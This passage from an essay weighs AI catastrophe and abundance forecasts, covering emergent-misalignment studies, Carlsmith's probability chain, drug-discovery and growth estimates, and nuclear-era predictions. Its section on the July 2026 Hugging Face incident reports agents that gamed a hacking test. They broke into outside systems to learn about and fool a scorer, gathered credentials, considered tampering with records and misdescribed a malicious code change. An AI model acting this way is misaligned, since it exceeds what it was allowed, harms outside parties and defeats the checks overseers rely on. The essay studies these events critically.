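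Other researchers have since caused emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less so. A few hundred harmless training examples restored good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests that some of the pattern already exists after the original training on human text. But researchers still don't know how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

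These results weaken Eden's case for ignoring malevolence. A model can learn to imitate malicious people from their writing, and a developer can bring out that behaviour without meaning to. The results also connect misuse with malevolence, because malicious people could deliberately bring out the behaviour that Betley and colleagues produced by accident.

These findings are much weaker evidence for a superintelligence that hates humanity. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. It also depended on how questions were worded. In one experiment, models trained on number sequences showed the strongest effect when the test questions had a format similar to the training data. A settled hatred of people would presumably not depend on the format of a question. Still, a model that only imitates malice could do real damage if someone gave it access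 to computers, weapons or money.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide better evidence about goals, because they planned and acted over several days. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw couldn't be used to retrieve the flag.

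For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and records of the agents' reasoning. Within hours, some of the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent much of their later effort looking for a way to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the flags alone would have earned a pass.

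METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

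About 60% of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or records. OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test, and METR found no motive to hurt people. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials behaved much as Omohundro predicted, since they were acquiring resources that might help with almost any approach to the task.

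The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human. "Indifference" fairly describes their conduct, although it doesn't quite fit their reasoning.

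Other behaviour doesn't fit the simple self-preservation argument. Some agents agreed to end their own attempts early, or risk ruining them, to collect information for the others. An agent that already expected to fail gave up little by doing this. But some had plenty of budget left and helped agents working on different tasks, so passing their own test can't have been their only aim. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour.

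The agents also put less effort into deceiving people than one would expect of a power-seeking superintelligence. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes in a summary of the same name that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. His example of a typical worst case is an agent's misleading description of a malicious code change. When the agents discussed tampering with their records, they were trying to fool the scorer.

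METR's findings about motives are uncertain. Its staff didn't have time to check the AI classifications closely, and the text an agent generates while working may not reveal what caused its behaviour. They did much of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised this choice, the narrow range of dates and OpenAI's power to redact the text. METR had already stated that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

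The setting also limits what we can conclude. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had given many of them tasks they could not complete honestly. The incident shows that AI systems can commit serious crimes in pursuit of a trivial goal, but it does not show how often they would do so in ordinary work, or that they would try to take power from humanity.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of the indifference scenario by dividing it into six premises, all concerning the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply them:

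| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
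| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The resulting probability is about 5%. It covers the permanent loss of human control, whether or not anyone dies, but excludes catastrophes that malicious people cause with AI. The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than Carlsmith's figure for Chernobyl. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that threshold.

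In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but quite modest changes to the premises could produce it:

| Change to the 2021 probabilities | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Third premise 10 percentage points higher | 6.4% |
| First two premises certain | 9.9% |
| First five premises each 10 points higher | 12.0% |
| First five premises each 10 points lower | 1.8% |

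Reasonable people could easily disagree by ten percentage points about any of these premises. If one person is ten points higher than Carlsmith on each of the first five and another is ten points lower, their overall estimates differ by a factor of almost seven. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

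The third row of results is relevant in late 2026 because companies now sell AI agents that make plans, and some systems are exceptionally good at mathematics or hacking. A forecaster might therefore treat the first two premises as nearly certain, which alone would almost double the 2021 estimate. But the forecaster should also reconsider the later premises. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, engineers have less time to make them safe beforehand, but people also learn about their faults from real incidents.

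*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument slightly differently, separating the claim that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with people's from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. This distinction helps in weighing the newer evidence. The models that Betley and colleagues trained support the claim that training can go wrong in unexpected ways, but they didn't seek power. The Hugging Face agents did acquire unauthorised access and resources, though only on a small scale compared with taking control of a society.

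Carlsmith's fourth premise also depends on how people respond to early warnings. He gave it a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected a good number of smaller failures before a very large one. In a post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident a major warning and possibly the last. Estimates for the later premises should fall if governments and companies respond well and rise if they don't.

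### Vivid stories and long chains

A detailed story about AI can make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect of detail with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave probabilities about three times as high on average. This is an error, known as the conjunction fallacy, because an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion.

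In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a long story about an AI system, Sable, that escapes and eventually destroys humanity. They offer it as an illustration and don't expect the details to come true. Readers may still find extinction more believable afterwards, because the story gives them a sequence of causes they can picture. But each added detail should make them less confident in the story as a whole. The story can still be legitimate evidence for a reader who had thought no such sequence was possible.

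Dividing an argument into steps, which seems to guard against this error, can push the estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's forecast, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him roughly a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives the first four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the next one should be higher. Trump won the nomination, but the method would have been flawed even if he had lost.

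Carlsmith knew about this complaint, and his probabilities are meant to allow for the earlier premises. He acknowledges that doing so is difficult. Here is an illustration of how much it can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is fundamentally hard, in which case each of three steps towards disaster has a 70% chance. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Before we know which is true, every step has a probability of 40%:

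Treating the steps as unrelated: 0.4³ = 6.4%
Allowing for what they have in common: 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 17.2%

A forecaster who forgot to update would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost three.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't reach a total above 53% with six steps or 35% with ten, however strong the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. To reach even 90% in six steps, they would need to average over 98% per step. They would probably reject the format, because they think many routes lead to the same disaster and a chain of premises counts only one. Carlsmith accepts that his total omits some routes, and says he would add a percentage point or two for other ways AI could seek and gain power.

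He tried to check for these effects by rewriting the argument in other forms. A version with three premises used probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and versions about avoiding catastrophe gave about a 95% chance of success. All of them agreed with his original 5%. But he had already worked out the six-step answer and deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the format had not influenced him. With fewer steps, a forecaster may also overlook how many separate things have to go wrong.

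Carlsmith also suspected that his social circle had influenced him. He discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about it than most people. He tried to adjust his probabilities for this but found it hard. The adjustment would lower his estimate, whereas allowing for the multiple-stage problem would raise it, and he had not measured either effect.

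## The best case: general prosperity and the end of disease

Carlsmith suspected that his worried friends had raised his estimate. The best-known optimists, by contrast, have an interest in people believing that AI will bring great benefits. Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman run Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined Google in 2012. Their interest is a reason to check their forecasts, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

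### Four optimistic forecasts

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. A "singularity" would follow in 2045, when the machine intelligence built that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. People would merge with the machines and escape disease and ageing. In 2024, he kept both dates in a sequel and told the *Guardian* that by the early 2030s, medicine would add a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passed.

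Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He was describing a future in which everything goes right, and he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, the predicted progress would be due between about 2031 and 2036.

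By then he expected doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. Cancer cases and deaths might fall by 95% or more, and the human lifespan might double to 150 years. He was less confident about poor countries. Perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest within five to ten years, and he called economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario". Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about the risks. He still thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, which made his earliest date about a year later than before. He also thought people had good odds of overcoming the dangers if they acted decisively.

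Hassabis said on American television in April 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the years to months or even weeks. He also expected "radical abundance", meaning an end to scarcity. In his own post about the interview, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, he was more cautious than the headlines, writing only that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease".

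In February 2026 he said that simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient", according to Fortune (2026). Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where he is trying to do this, was still testing its cancer drugs in the laboratory and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of 2026. In January 2025 he had hoped to begin them by the end of 2025.

Altman's forecasts are mostly about wealth. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", he estimated that within ten years the United States could pay every adult about $13,500 a year from taxes on large companies and land. That forecast depends on Congress creating the taxes and AI producing the growth. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), he expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He also thought intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach, borrowing a phrase from a 1954 speech about nuclear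 power.

### How AI might speed up medicine

Amodei imagines AI doing more than analysing biologists' data. It would act as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new methods. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or sequence DNA, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often.

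He has two main pieces of evidence. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many discoveries were made later than they could have been. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. CRISPR is a good example, but its importance became clear only in hindsight. Biologists have noticed many other oddities in bacteria, and nobody knows how many could become useful tools.

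Even after a discovery, a drug has to go through development, and AI may speed up only part of that. The overall gain is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. Take a drug that needs four years of discovery and laboratory work and six years of clinical trials and approval:

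| What AI accelerates | Development time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 1 |
| Laboratory stage, tenfold | 6.4 years | 1.6 |
| Laboratory stage, a thousandfold | 6.0 years | 1.7 |
| Laboratory stage tenfold, trials twofold | 3.4 years | 2.9 |
| Both stages, tenfold | 1 year | 10 |

Speeding up the laboratory stage a thousandfold instead of tenfold saves less than five more months. Hassabis's figure could therefore be correct and still make little difference to how long patients wait.

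Amodei anticipated this problem. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- a lack of good data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics.

Because of these limits, he predicts a tenfold acceleration and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He expects researchers to find ways around some of them over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what they now learn from live animals.

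Amodei also thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and weaker drugs do need larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit, researchers need about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the benefit in standard deviations. A drug with a d of 0.25 needs 256 patients per group, but one that works four times as well needs only 16. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug might be achievable.

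But some trials have to be large or long no matter how well the drug works. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, they have to wait for untreated people to develop the disease, unless they find a reliable early marker of it. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus.

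The formula measures only the time each drug takes, so it also leaves out two ways AI could help. AI could find more good candidates. With ten times as many, companies could eventually produce ten times as many medicines a year without shortening any trial, if they could find enough patients, doctors and money. AI could also improve the candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

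Some of Amodei's predictions would take more than a century of ordinary progress. He says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that this would eliminate most cancer by 2100. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100 and 95% in almost 150. The lifespan of 150 is a bigger leap. Amodei acknowledges that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mainly because fewer children died, and demographers have estimated that curing all cancer would add only about three years. To reach 150, doctors would have to slow ageing itself, which drugs have done in rats.

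Inventing a treatment doesn't by itself end a disease. A cheap measles vaccine has existed since 1963, and measles still killed about 107,500 people in 2023, according to the World Health Organization.

### Growth and the tasks that stay slow

The argument for rapid economic growth starts from the supply of labour. A company that buys more machines today also has to find people to work with them. If AI and robots could do those jobs, it could buy the workers too. It could then use the extra output to buy still more machines, and so on. In the simplest model of a fully automated economy,

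growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation

If owners in a fully automated economy invest 20% of output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by only 1.6% a year. If the same dollar's worth produces $2, it grows by 35%. Explosive growth therefore requires both full automation and machines that quickly produce output worth their price. AI research could help by improving the machines, and the growth rate would then rise over time.

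Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why this might not happen. They drew on William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of spending. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Farmers became much more productive, but people can eat only so much, so economic growth came to depend on other industries. AI could likewise make office work much more productive and leave growth dependent on other kinds of work.

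How much the slow tasks matter depends on how easily people can replace them with the fast ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Imagine that AI makes half of the economy 100 times as productive and leaves the other half unchanged:

Hard to substitute (elasticity 0.5): output grows by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98
Easy to substitute (elasticity 2): output grows by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30

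The first line repeats the bottleneck formula. If a patient needs both a diagnosis and an operation, abundant free diagnoses do not make up for the lack of a surgeon.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that AI would take over or assist with 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their value, and cut their costs by 14.4%, then multiplied the two figures. Even if AI made those tasks free, the gain would be under 5%. He and Amodei disagree mostly about the share of tasks AI will affect. Acemoglu's share now looks too small, because the agents of late 2026 can do technical work that earlier models could not, but nobody has measured the right one.

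In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu defended the possibility that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year. If the tasks people still do limit output, automating 90% of tasks can raise it at most tenfold, and automating 99% can raise it at most a hundredfold. This bottleneck largely disappears if AI and robots can do almost everything. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and thought most of them were unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because regulation and physical shortages might prevent it.

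Predictions of explosive growth and predictions of a ceiling could both be right. An economy that could grow only tenfold before reaching a bottleneck would still grow by an average of 26% a year if it got there in a decade, which people living through it would call explosive.

Amodei is less sure about growth than about medicine, because an economy involves so many human constraints. His dream scenario would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Ten years of 20% growth would raise his starting figure of $2,000 to $12,400, close to China's roughly $13,000. But the region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year, which would reduce the result to about $9,700 per person, somewhat short of China's level.

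### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Companies use "AI-designed" for quite different contributions. These are some of the best-known drugs to reach trials of whether they work:

| Drug and company | What AI or simulation did | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Chose the target in the body and designed the molecule | 71 with a lung-scarring disease | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml at the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo |
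| REC-994, Recursion | Found a new use for an existing compound | 62 with malformed blood vessels in the brain | Early signs of benefit did not last, and the company stopped |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Helped choose the targets | 91 with eczema | No better than placebo |
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Helped design the molecule | About 1,800 with psoriasis, in two trials | Clearer skin than on placebo |

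The rentosertib result, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, is encouraging but fragile. Only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo. The 95% confidence intervals for the change overlap, at +11 to +186 ml for the drug and −116 to +76 ml for the placebo. The trial lasted 12 weeks, and its main purpose was to check safety. Insilico began the project in 2019 and took about 18 months to find a molecule worth developing. Six years after the project began, the drug still needed a much larger trial, which is the pattern the bottleneck formula predicts.

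Takeda's December 2025 trial results for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, are stronger evidence that computers can help design a drug that works. But biologists already knew that blocking zasocitinib's target treats psoriasis, and since 2022 another company had been selling a drug that blocks the same target. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether AI can find the causes of diseases that nobody understands.

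Jayatunga and colleagues tallied the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with about 29% historically. With only ten drugs, though, the true rate for AI-discovered drugs could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. AI seems to have helped chemists make safer molecules, but it was too early to tell whether it had helped them choose better targets.

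AI companies have since reported progress in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes experiments in which the company's model matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that attach to chosen targets. A protein that attaches to its target in a dish may still fail in a patient. Anthropic also plans to look for drugs against neglected diseases, but R&D World reports that the company didn't explain what it would do with promising candidates. Someone would have to pay for clinical trials, the slowest part of developing a drug.

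### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) claimed that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* describes how Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude agents search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd enzyme in viruses that attack bacteria. Anthropic says such an analysis can take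 an experienced scientist weeks or months.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had taken the work. He suggested that the information might somehow have entered Claude's training, but he thought it more plausible that human knowledge and direction had contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

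Yoon and colleagues have evidence that Claude wasn't simply recalling his work. Its session records show it examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. The researchers traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But that doesn't settle how much the scientists' choices helped. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing.

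Even if Claude deserves full credit, nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. The Anthropic scientists have not shown that it can edit genes, and no journal has reviewed their paper. Finkelstein thinks AI is better at finding something rare among many possibilities than at making an imaginative breakthrough. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says much of biology consists of fiddly, one-off experiments, and robots aren't close to doing them.

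The history of CRISPR gives a rough idea of how much faster early research could speed up a new medicine. Biologists first described the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and turned them into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in 2023. If AI had made the first 25 years ten times as fast and left the other 11 unchanged, the medicine would have arrived after 13.5 years instead of 36. That would have helped many patients, but the overall speed-up is about 2.7 times, far from tenfold.

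### More code without more output

Software is a useful early test of the growth argument, because programmers adopted AI quickly and their work leaves detailed records. In 2025 the company Faros AI published data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes than teams that used it little. But their colleagues took 91% longer to review each change, and Faros found no significant link between a company's use of AI and its overall performance. The data are observational, so busier teams may have been quicker to adopt AI. The results still fit the bottleneck formula. If writing code is 30% of the work of producing software, making it instantaneous speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.4.

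People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on a random half. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The result applies to those tools and to people working on projects they knew well. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it found signs of a speed-up but couldn't measure it reliably, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they find AI useful, but faster programming makes a company or a country richer only if people use what the programmers make.

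### Four hopes and four fears

The optimistic predictions have a good deal in common with the frightening ones. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and sorted what they found into four pairs:

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
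| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: having no useful role |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In each pair, the difference between the hope and the fear depends on control. A machine that can do everyone's job gives people leisure only if they share in what it produces; otherwise it ruins them. A story about Descartes, probably untrue, combines hope and fear in a single machine. As Brewminate retells it, he built a clockwork replica of his lost daughter and took it on a voyage, and the sailors were so horrified when it sat up that they threw it overboard.

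Most versions of the best and worst cases assume that machines will become very powerful. Eden found that careful accounts of the singularity, whether hopeful or fearful, all involve superintelligence, accelerating progress and a sharp break in history. Amodei's essay on the risks of powerful AI reuses the definition from his essay on its benefits.

Evidence that machines are becoming more powerful should therefore raise both forecasts. Imagine someone who gives very powerful AI a 40% chance this century. If it arrives, this person expects abundance with a probability of 50%, a catastrophe with a probability of 10%, and something in between otherwise:

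| Chance of very powerful AI | Chance of abundance | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 40% | 8% |

A new result that doubles the chance of powerful AI also doubles the chances of abundance and catastrophe, so someone who becomes both more hopeful and more afraid may be reasoning well. Being sure of abundance while giving catastrophe almost no chance is harder to justify, because it requires separate evidence that people will stay in control. Without that evidence, the forecast may reflect desirability bias, the habit of rating an outcome as more likely because one wants it.

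Other evidence is mainly about control and should move the two forecasts in opposite directions. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about both skill and control, since the agents showed considerable skill and their developers failed to contain them. The enzyme discovery, if it holds up, is evidence only of skill.

Some of these hopes could be met with much less powerful machines. The AI model that earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize predicted the structures of 200 million proteins in a year, when determining just one could take a biologist years. It can't make plans or seek power. Tools like this could lead to better medicines even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and malicious people could also do some harm with AI without one.

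## How past forecasts about nuclear technology turned out

People once had hopes and fears about nuclear technology very similar to those now held about strong AI, and most of the dates they gave have passed. Few of them stated probabilities, so we can calculate Brier scores for only a handful of their forecasts. The famous predictions show some of the ways forecasters go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens, because people keep quoting the ones that were strikingly wrong or right.

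### Atomic plenty

The chemist Frederick Soddy helped discover that radioactive elements turn into other elements. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909) he wrote that people who could control this process could transform deserts, thaw the poles and make the world "one smiling Garden of Eden". H. G. Wells dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's book. In the novel a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and atomic engines enter industry in 1953. A war fought with "atomic bombs" destroys the great cities later that decade, and the survivors form a world government and share out the new wealth.

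Wells's dates were close. An American reactor first generated electricity in December 1951, and real atomic bombs came about a decade before his fictional ones. The predicted abundance has not arrived. Reactors now supply around 9% of the world's electricity, and the poles are thawing, but not because of nuclear energy. Soddy gave no date for his forecast, so strictly it can't be proved wrong.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". His defenders say he was thinking of fusion, which the AEC was researching in secret, rather than the fission reactors that companies were about to build. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. His staff's suggestions for the speech were about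 fission. Days later, when radio reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Strauss compared cheap electricity to water, which many homes then received without a meter, so he expected power cheap enough for a flat fee, not free power. The electricity industry still didn't believe him. The president of a Cleveland utility called the idea a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel lowers it by 20%, and the customer still pays for the power station and the wires. Strauss had also told his audience that he was speaking for himself and that a serious government body ought not to make predictions.

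The same passage of the speech promised an end to great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. Atlantic Council (2018) argues that much of this came true. That is fair for travel. Famines also became much rarer, but only after the worst one of the century, which began in China five years after the speech. American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to about 79, a real gain but hardly the lifespan "far longer than ours" that the speech promised. Nuclear technology had little to do with most of this progress, which shows that someone can be right that life will improve but wrong about which invention will improve it.

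Official planners' numerical forecasts were further off than Strauss's prediction. In 1974 the IAEA projected more than 4,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, but the world had only about 350. The AEC expected about a thousand American reactors, and there were 104. Much of this error came from overestimating electricity demand. American electricity use had been doubling every ten years. At that rate it would have grown by a factor of 2^2.6, or about six, from 1974 to 2000, but it only doubled. Overestimated demand therefore explains a factor of about three in the American forecast, which leaves another factor of about three for high costs, delays and public opposition. A planner with no feelings about nuclear power could have overestimated demand just by extending the trend.

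Project Plowshare was far less useful than its promoters had expected. From 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to use nuclear explosions for digging and mining. Edward Teller wanted to blast out a harbour in Alaska, and planners considered a new canal across Central America. The Sedan test of 1962 moved about 12 million tons of Nevada desert and spread fallout over several states. Three later explosions released natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody bought it. The programme ended in 1977, after 27 tests, without any commercial use. The idea wasn't impossible, since the Soviet Union sealed a burning gas well with a nuclear explosion in 1966.

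### Explosions and new nuclear states

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a British official, said that a dozen or more states could build nuclear weapons within perhaps six years. He argued that if enough states had enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. He claimed to know this with "the certainty of statistical truth", and said it would happen within ten years at most if governments failed to agree on limits. China tested a bomb in 1964, but there has been no nuclear explosion outside test and engineering programmes since 1945.

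The statistics don't support his deadline. If the chance of an explosion is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1% yearly risk of an explosion means a risk of about 10% over ten years, 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. To be 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow would have needed a yearly risk of about 26%, and he had no evidence for one that high. His argument shows only that an explosion would happen eventually, provided the yearly risk doesn't keep falling.

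President Kennedy hedged his forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25. In 1975 there were seven, counting Israel and also India, which had tested its first device in 1974. Today there are nine, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

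Critics of nuclear alarm often quote Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear-armed countries without the rest of his answer. He was responding to a reporter's question about the stalled talks on banning nuclear tests, and he qualified his warning with "unless we are successful". In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. Kennedy described what might happen if those efforts failed but gave no probability, so we can't calculate a Brier score for his forecast.

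The experts in Senator Richard Lugar's survey did give probabilities. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported the answers of 85 specialists in weapons and national security. For an attack with a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years, the average was 29.2% and the median 20%. No such attack happened, so the average has a Brier score of

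(0.292 − 0)² = 0.085

The survey asked about three other kinds of attack as well:

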